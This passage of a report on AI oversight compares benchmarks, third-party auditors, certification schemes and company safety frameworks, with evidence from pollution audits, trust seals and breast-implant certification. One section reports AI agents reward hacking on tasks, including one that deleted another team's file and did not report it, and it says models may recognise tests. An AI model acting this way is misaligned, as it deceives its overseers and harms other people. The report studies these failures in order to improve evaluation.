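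This would help with a certificate for a named version of a model, because a developer could not quietly submit a safer version for testing. It could also help in the perplexity dispute, since rival companies could measure their models on the same secret text. But *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that everybody has to trust the hardware's makers, and it cites a practical attack on such hardware called BadRAM. Sealed hardware also cannot fix a bad test, because it can prove that a model scored 98 per cent for harmlessness but does not help anyone decide what harmlessness means.

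### Using a benchmark to fail a system

Some differences between models are large enough to survive most of these objections. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in early December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks whose items the company keeps private. One measures reward hacking, here meaning how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

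| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance could easily explain the gap between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent, but not the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. A regulator could set the limit anywhere from 19 to 50 per cent and reach the same verdict on all eight models. A limit of 5 per cent would be harder to defend, because a slightly different choice of scenarios might change whether Claude Opus 5.5 passes.

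The cheating rates do not simply follow capability, either. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had fairly similar strict scores on Humanity's First Exam, 63 and 57 per cent, but Gemini cheated about 15 times as often. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but this is the kind of difference that Ren and colleagues wanted safety benchmarks to find.

People may mean different things by cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined the model's own ability to exclude such help, it used the program in none of five attempts. Some of what testers count as cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of vague instructions, though deleting another team's file would be hard to defend that way.

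Testers can also make cheating easier to spot. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. Testers then don't have to rely on human or AI judges, who can be unreliable.

Cheating on small tasks may predict larger problems. Cawley (2026) raises this concern in the headline of a report on the tracker, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives some evidence for it, reporting Anthropic's August 2026 finding that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways.

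Many of the problems with benchmarks make models look safer than they are. A model may have seen the questions, recognised the test or failed in a way that nobody thought to look for. None of these problems would explain a bad result, such as an agent cheating in most of its runs, so a regulator could use a benchmark to refuse a model without treating a good score as proof of safety.

Benchmarks can also fail a good model because of faulty questions, unclear rules or grading mistakes. These errors are easier to correct than mistaken passes, because each failure is an answer that a person can read and the developer can dispute. If a developer shows that 30 of its 50 failures came from badly written questions, the regulator can discount those failures. But reviewing the passes can't reveal dangerous answers that the test never prompted.

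The arrangement does not work if the regulator has no other evidence, because a model that avoids failing will then go on sale and its developer will advertise that it passed. To approve a model, the regulator would also need evidence about how the developer limits repeated attempts, monitors the model in use and responds when something goes wrong. Much of this would come from auditors.

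## Whether auditors paid by the companies they audit report accurately

In most audit markets, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor can lose clients by being strict. Auditors can see which of their competitors keep their clients, which gives them a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe.

Auditors also have reasons to be honest. Some must follow professional rules, most have consciences, and a report that nobody believes is of little use to the client. Finding out which incentives are stronger requires checking the auditors' work, and the best evidence comes from factories in India.

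### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for filing false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

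Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, given how little they were paid. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. In interviews, auditors and plant representatives said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They chose about half the plants at random to stay under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely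 their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The table gives the results for particulates, an air pollutant that the researchers measured in boiler chimneys.

| Readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
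|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors seem to have preferred numbers just under the limit, which made a plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

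Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator ordered a power disconnection or threatened closure in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but rarely in those against plants just above it.

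The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes. Three of them began together. The fourth, a bonus for accuracy, began at the start of the second year, and reported pollution jumped at that point, which suggests that the bonus helped.

### Trust seals for websites

Gujarat's plants were legally required to have an audit, but when certification is voluntary, the companies that apply may differ from those that don't. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with websites that had none. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, and the difference was still significant when only complex commercial sites were compared.

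Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which here means that less trustworthy sites are more likely to seek a lax certificate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 websites are honest. Only a tenth of the honest sites apply for a certificate, because most already have customers who trust them, but a quarter of the 100 dubious sites apply. If the certifier approves every applicant, 25 of the 115 certified sites are dubious (22 per cent), compared with 75 of the 885 uncertified sites (about 8 per cent).

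TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. But we can learn little from a rejection rate without knowing who applied. In the example, a 12 per cent rejection rate would exclude about 14 applicants. Even if all 14 were dubious, 11 per cent of the certified sites would still be dubious, compared with 10 per cent of the rest.

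TRUSTe also described its standards as covering privacy. A site could honestly explain what it did with personal data and still be unsafe in other ways, though visitors who saw a "trust" seal probably expected more.

The certifier had little financial reason to be stricter. Edelman observes in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that tough rules are unlikely when certifiers earn money for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. They are still possible, since a competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements. Edelman found that this seal had some positive value, though it was limited.

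Adverse selection is a greater risk with voluntary AI certificates than with compulsory audits. An unknown start-up with a risky agent has more to gain from a certificate than Google does. When Illinois starts to require audits of every large frontier developer in 2028, readers will be unable to infer anything about a developer's character from the fact that it was audited, and will have to look at the findings.

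### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its breast implants under EU rules. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system, as the rules required for this type of device. According to its own account of the case, *PIP breast implants*, it never tested the implants.

French regulators inspected PIP's premises in March 2010, after reports of safety problems increased and the company gave inconsistent answers. They found that PIP was using industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. More than 300,000 women had received implants that PIP made in the previous decade, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds TÜV Rheinland negligent in certifying faulty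 breast implants*.

In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or check business records (TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*), but they did have to take extra steps when they saw evidence of a problem (Jones Day, 2019). France's supreme court took a stricter view in October 2018, ruling that TÜV Rheinland should have checked the implants and the records of raw materials, and made surprise visits, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*.

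According to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*, a court later held that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, should have noticed that the amount of gel PIP ordered from 2002 onwards did not match the number of implants it made. The court also held that TÜV Rheinland must compensate 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it could not have detected the fraud.

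The PIP case shows how little an auditor, even an honest one, may learn from the records a company chooses to present. It does not show that payment corrupted the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim, and PIP's founder went to prison partly for defrauding it.

An AI auditor could look for the same kind of mismatch. Suppose a developer declares three training runs that account for 60 per cent of the computing power it used that year. If it can't explain the other 40 per cent, the auditor should ask whether it trained another model. The auditor would need some access to billing records but wouldn't have to judge what makes a model safe.

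### New York City's bias audits

New York City has one of the first laws to require audits of AI products. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by race and sex, and must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023 (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*).

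Auditors report an "impact ratio" for each group. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They looked for the audit reports and notices that New York City requires from employers that use automated hiring tools. They found only 18 audit reports, and 13 notices telling applicants that an employer used such a tool. This does not show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool carries enough weight in the hiring decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey,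 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* suggests one reason is that the city can fine an employer at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while publishing a bad result might invite a much more expensive discrimination case.

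Honest auditors can contribute to a misleading public record when the companies they audit decide whether to publish the reports. Suppose auditors correctly find bias at 60 of 100 employers. The other 40 all publish their reports, but only six of the 60 do. Of the 46 published reports, 87 per cent are favourable.

A larger collection suggests that employers did not hide everything. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 audits by 11 auditors, and 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. They found more trouble with the quality of the work:

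- In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all the missing applicants came from a single group, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could really have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, 28 per cent could have been.
- Some auditors used invented applicants, and at least one produced their scores with a random number generator.
- One auditor stated whether tools "passed" its standards, and the researchers could find no published audit in which it had failed one.

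DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York state comptroller's December 2025 audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department responsible. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

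Frontier developers will find the Illinois audits harder to avoid, because they can't decide for themselves whether the law covers them and can't withhold an unfavourable report, though they can redact it.

### How frontier AI differs

An AI auditor with four frontier developers as clients loses a quarter of its work if one leaves, compared with about 7 per cent for a Gujarat audit team with 15 plants, so each client has more power over the AI auditor. Credit ratings provide some evidence that this matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

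Auditors may also be more careful when there are few of them. If there are only three well-known AI auditors, people will remember which one approved a model that later caused a disaster. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation keeps auditors honest more effectively in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history suggests it is not enough without a regulator.

AI audits are also harder to check than chimney readings, which an engineer can repeat ten days later. A second AI auditor can rerun a test if the developer has kept the same version of the model, and can recount the hours in the time sheets. But two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a risk is "remote" or "serious". Repeat checks would catch false facts more reliably than lenient opinions, and much of a frontier audit consists of opinions.

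Secrecy makes frontier AI audits harder to recheck. The engineers who rechecked plants in Gujarat needed little more than access to a chimney and a drain. Anyone repeating a frontier audit may need to see the model's internals and the security arrangements for its weights, and each extra person with that access could leak or steal something. Government testers with security clearances might be a reasonable choice for this work.

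There are no comparable figures on how often frontier AI auditors misreport. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is encouraging, but other assessors may have less freedom to publish. The Gujarat results give good reason to expect some bias in favour of the client, though not the same 29 per cent rate.

### Changing who chooses and pays

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system similar to Gujarat's. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits AI auditors and assigns them to audits, paid for by fees from developers that opt in. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly. One reason the paper gives for relying on private auditors is that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to be independent and expert.

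The clearinghouse's weak point is that its fee is voluntary. If six developers each paid $10 million a year and one threatened to leave after a harsh report, the clearinghouse would risk losing a sixth of its budget. It would then have much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hired by the developer. Congress could make the fee compulsory. If that is politically impossible, developers could commit to several years of payments before they know what the auditors will find.

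Pooled funding without assignment would not achieve much either, because the developer could still pick the auditor it expected to be most lenient. If auditors were assigned but their fees were not fixed, a developer could offer too little for the auditor to do the work properly.

Random assignment is harder with three qualified auditors than with dozens, especially if only one of them knows much about biological weapons. An auditor also needs months to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients. A three-year assignment that the developer can't end early would give the auditor time to learn and little reason to fear the developer. The auditor's employees might still hope for a job at the developer afterwards, so the rules would also need a waiting period before they could take one.

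Cost should not be an obstacle. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their reform cost $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and brought benefits of $7,300. Auditing a frontier AI model costs far more, but developing one is also expensive.

### Checking the auditors' work

An auditor with a guaranteed fee could also do nothing and keep the money, so repeat checks were an important part of the Gujarat package. If inspectors recheck a fifth of all audits at random, a team with 15 audits a year has a 96 per cent chance of at least one recheck. At that rate, an AI auditor with two frontier clients has only a 36 per cent chance. But with so few developers, the government could afford to recheck some of the facts in every audit.

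The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a permanent non-profit overseer that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but that did not become law. An overseer of this kind would be easier to introduce in AI than a clearinghouse, because it would leave the market for audits as it is. It would need staff who can recognise a bad audit. New York City's department apparently lacked such staff when it found one problem where the comptroller found 17.

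### Rules for auditors, and what readers can see

California's ban on paying verifiers by result is sensible but easy to get around without breaking it. If a developer pays a flat $3 million a year and renews the contract only after favourable reports, the payment in practice still depends on the result.

Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, and its rules can forbid obvious conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, bars certifiers from advising their clients. But accreditation has a poor record as the only safeguard. Gujarat's regulator had certified the auditors who filed false readings, and TÜV Rheinland was an officially recognised certifier when it missed the fraud at PIP.

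Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before they start, and to state in the report what they left out. A firm that helped design a safety control should not judge it, and a customer can't tell from a favourable summary whether the assessor helped design the control. Such disclosure takes little effort, and a sentence such as "we have not tested the implants" on PIP's certificate might have led some surgeons to ask who had. But it does not stop an auditor from lying about what it did assess.

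To make reports harder to hide, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Auditors could also register each audit when it begins, so that outsiders would know it existed even if the developer later cancelled it or never published it.

None of these remedies helps if the auditor is assigned to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. New York's law, for example, requires hiring tools to be tested for bias by race and sex but not by age or disability. Even an auditor with guaranteed pay and complete access to a tool would have no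 duty under that law to check whether it rejects everyone over 50.

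## Whether a published minimum changes what developers do

An accurate audit may not change what a developer does. If an auditor reports that a developer did 160 hours of expert testing instead of the 200 it promised, the developer might do all 200 next year, or it might keep falling short because no customer complained.

Supporters of a published minimum expect it to stop the worst conduct and help buyers tell careful developers from careless ones. Sceptics expect developers to do no more than the minimum, because exceeding it costs more and earns the same certificate.

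Suppose three developers spend 20, 80 and 200 hours on expert testing before each release, an average of 100, and a standard then requires 100 hours. If the supporters are right, the developers will spend 100, 100 and 200 hours, and the average will rise to 133. If the sceptics are right, the first two will still increase their testing to 100 hours, but the third will cut its testing to 100, and the average won't change. The standard could still reduce the overall danger if most of it came from the developer that did only 20 hours. But if the third developer has the most capable model, the model that most needs testing will get half as much as before.

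### When a minimum helps buyers

Suppose a careful chatbot costs $70,000 a year to provide and is worth $100,000 to a hospital, while a careless one costs $20,000 and is worth $30,000. The hospital can't tell them apart and thinks half the chatbots on sale are careful, so it will pay at most $65,000, the average of the two values. The careful developer would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market. A minimum that the careless chatbot can't meet would bring the careful developer back.

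| | What the hospital can buy | Value | Cost | Gain to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Careless chatbot | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Sensible minimum | Careful chatbot | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Minimum that adds $25,000 of useless paperwork | Careful chatbot | $100,000 | $95,000 | $5,000 |

The sensible minimum triples the gain, but the minimum that adds paperwork leaves everyone worse off than having no minimum. Even the sensible one can hurt other buyers. For example, a shop that values a careful chatbot at only $50,000 would have been happy with the careless one, but under the minimum it can't afford either.

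In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland showed that quality tends to fall in markets of this kind, where buyers can't judge it. A minimum standard makes society better off in some cases, although it is not generally the ideal solution. It is more likely to help where buyers care a lot about quality and good quality is cheap to provide. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably do better than a compulsory minimum. Certification would show a hospital which chatbots met the standard, while a shop could still buy one that didn't.

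In a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that quality can deteriorate in this way but found that this alone does not justify a minimum. Whether one is justified depends largely on good suppliers' costs. If the careful developer's skills also reduced the cost of providing its chatbot to only $15,000, it would stay in the market without a minimum.

These models mostly describe buyers who get less than they paid for. But the victims of a biological attack may never have bought a chatbot, and a certificate that helps hospitals choose among AI systems does not protect those victims if the attacker can still buy one that was carelessly built. The case for a compulsory minimum is therefore stronger for catastrophic risks than for ordinary poor quality.

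Leland also found that a profession that sets its own minimum will probably set it too high, because a high standard keeps out competitors and raises prices. Critics of an industry-run standards body for AI usually fear that it would set the minimum too low. The same standard could be too high in some respects and too low in others if large developers had it require a lot of documentation, which a start-up can hardly afford, but place few limits on how fast anyone may build more capable models.

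### What certificates changed in other industries

Certified companies often perform better than uncertified ones, but they may have been better to begin with. If a factory had two accidents a year before it got its certificate and still has two, the certificate didn't make it safer, even if the uncertified factory next door has five.

David Levine and Michael Toffel dealt with this problem in a 2010 study of ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. They studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

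Matching can't remove every difference, because a company may seek a certificate just as it prepares to expand. The growth in sales may have come from better management, or simply from new customers who buy only from certified suppliers. The study measured how the companies and their employees fared, not whether the products improved.

In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied an outcome closer to safety, compliance with government regulations, at about 3,700 American facilities. Some had joined ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. After allowing for differences between facilities that joined and those that didn't, they found that joining improved compliance. This is encouraging because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, mostly tells an organisation how to manage itself. But these facilities already had legal limits to meet and inspectors who could penalise them, while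 a frontier developer has few such limits to comply with, however good its management system is.

Standards without outside checks have a worse record. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported that chemical companies in Responsible Care, an industry code that then had no independent audits, were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it.

### The White House commitments

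In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and labeling AI-generated images and sound. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments and no system for checking whether companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed 76 per cent of the time, and resolved their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

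The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Most companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which was among the weakest areas.

A company may have scored zero only because it did not publish what it does. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to reveal its security measures to thieves. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Labelling images and sound had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no image or audio models automatically got full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

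The scoring is also inconsistent. Palantir gets no credit for protecting model weights in the paper's text but full marks in its figures. The yes-or-no questions were also rather vague, and two researchers disagreed on a quarter of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to the wording of the commitments.

The study can't show whether the promises changed anything. Every company met the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies may have done that anyway to advertise their products. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent, perhaps because companies that already behaved this way were readier to promise it. To measure the effect of the commitments, someone would have had to score the companies before they signed.

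### Safety frameworks scored like those of other dangerous industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher standard. The paper, from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs itself. Scores run from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment, and a commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will".

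The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept.

A company that copied the best-scoring text on each criterion from its competitors would get 54 per cent, three times the median. This is useful to anyone setting a minimum, because a developer can't easily call a commitment impossible if a competitor has already made it. Sixteen of the 65 best texts came from companies outside the leading five. Nvidia, for instance, commits to regular safety drills. But a company with less dangerous models may find it easier to promise a lot.

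Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised in their frameworks, without checking whether they kept the promises or whether the promised procedures were any good. xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had led readers to expect. SaferAI helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since changed a great deal.

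### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than safety frameworks. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

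The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. As a result, the four indicators on existential safety count for as much as the ten on information sharing. The experts saw summaries of the EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws, but only as background, so a good grade doesn't mean a company complies with the code or those laws.

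The table puts the results beside those of the other two studies. A dash means the study did not cover the company. The earlier index scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
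| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | – | – | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

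In the White House study, IBM scored 53 per cent, Salesforce 50, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37 each. Palantir and Scale AI scored between 37 and 47, but the exact scores differ between the study's text and its figures. Among the safety frameworks, G42's scored 24 per cent, Magic's 11 and Naver's 10.

The three leading companies' index scores hardly moved in six months, whereas one would expect them to rise if bad grades shamed companies into improving. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, which shows how arbitrary a pass mark can be. Larger changes, such as xAI's fall, are also hard to interpret, because the institute had added two indicators and a new expert since the previous edition.

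The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies say. Some of its indicators also reflect its own opinions about AI policy. A company gains credit for answering the institute's survey. It also gains credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, although a developer could run excellent tests and disagree with that call.

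### Promises that became weaker

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is weakening before governments have replaced it. If a minimum consists of companies' own promises, the companies can lower it at any time.

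Some developers' safety frameworks make their commitments depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's third framework, for example, lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. If two developers each promise to keep their safeguards unless a competitor weakens its own, both can weaken theirs without breaking a promise once a third company does.

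In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments as material changes too lowers that share to a little under half.

For the eight revisions that came with some explanation, a reader could not properly identify 64 per cent of the material changes from the company's own account. About half the time the account mentioned the general topic, and otherwise it didn't mention the change at all. Google DeepMind, for instance, once set a threshold for AI that speeds up research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", though the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

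An AI model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Other models agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had fully announced a change or only hinted at it. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain.

Zhu's data also allow a rough test of whether developers treat a legal minimum as the most they need to do. California's SB 53, which requires a framework but sets few limits on its content, took effect in January 2026. If companies had taken the law as permission to do less, weakening should have become more common afterwards. Weakenings made up 78 per cent of changes to existing commitments before that date and 72 per cent after it. This is weak evidence, because it covers only a dozen revisions, but it suggests that competition was already leading companies to weaken their commitments before the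 law took effect.

Companies also added commitments in 2026. Meta's revision that year added 57 commitments and weakened 11, while Anthropic's added 26 and weakened 56. Both predictions may therefore be partly right, since Meta had promised little and promised more as legal deadlines approached, while Anthropic had promised a lot and promised less. It is hard to attribute either change to the laws because both companies had other reasons to revise.

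A minimum that only describes existing practice will change little about what the leading developers do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the safety measures in a draft of the EU's Code with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, and found that companies had already described many similar practices. These precedents make the Code easier to defend as realistic, but the companies that set them can meet the matching parts of the Code without doing anything new.

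### How fast a standard can change

The EU took about 41 months from requesting standards for the AI Act to citing the first one. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release ten in that time. ISO reviews its published standards at least every five years, so the developer could release another 15 models before a standard is reviewed.

One way to make rules last is to write them more vaguely. In discussing the EU's Code, the European think tank interface says that overly specific rules go out of date before they apply, but that making them too vague leaves companies unsure how to comply.

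Drafters can avoid some of this by separating the parts of a standard that go out of date quickly from those that don't. The level of harm people will tolerate need not change with every model, so a legislature could set it for years at a time. Only the test questions would need frequent updates, such as the monthly updates in China's standard.

Tiers can also help a standard stay current as models become more capable. A standard might require much stronger security for a model that gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon, and ordinary security for one that doesn't. Testers can then assign a more capable model to the higher tier without anyone having to amend the standard. California dropped a two-tier scheme from SB 813, but those tiers separated minimum from advanced practice, not safer models from more dangerous ones.

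A tier does not protect against a danger that its drafters did not foresee. Nine of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. A tiered standard therefore needs a rule for dangers that no tier covers, such as a duty to delay a release while experts assess them.

A regulator could also raise the minimum every year to match what the better companies already do. Developers could not settle at the same minimum for long, but the leaders would have a reason to hold back. A developer that does 200 hours of testing this year may have to do 200 every year, and with only six large developers, each would know how much its own conduct affects the rule. Publishing grades for performance above the minimum would give the leaders some reward for doing more.

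Fast revision is only safe if outsiders can see what has changed. SB 53 requires a justification when a developer materially modifies its framework, and the EU's Code requires a changelog. Zhu proposes that developers also list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information with almost no extra work. Without such a record, an auditor who reads only the latest version will check the developer against a weakened commitment and may never learn that it was once stronger.

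### What would make developers comply

Outside testers can find faults, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen lists include ways to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix the faults. The factories in Gujarat fit this view, since pollution fell most at the plants the regulator was most likely to punish.

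Customers can supply some of the pressure to meet a standard. Suppose compliance costs a developer $50 million a year, mostly in delayed releases. If only hospitals insist on the standard and they bring in $10 million of profit a year, the developer will give up their business. If governments and banks insist too, and the three groups together bring in $80 million, it will comply. Large buyers therefore have much more influence if they agree on one standard than if each writes its own.

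There is little evidence yet that buyers of AI use this influence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the index raises questions about vendors, but its scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A buyer who wanted to avoid every company with a poor grade would also have few alternatives, because the best overall grade is a C+.

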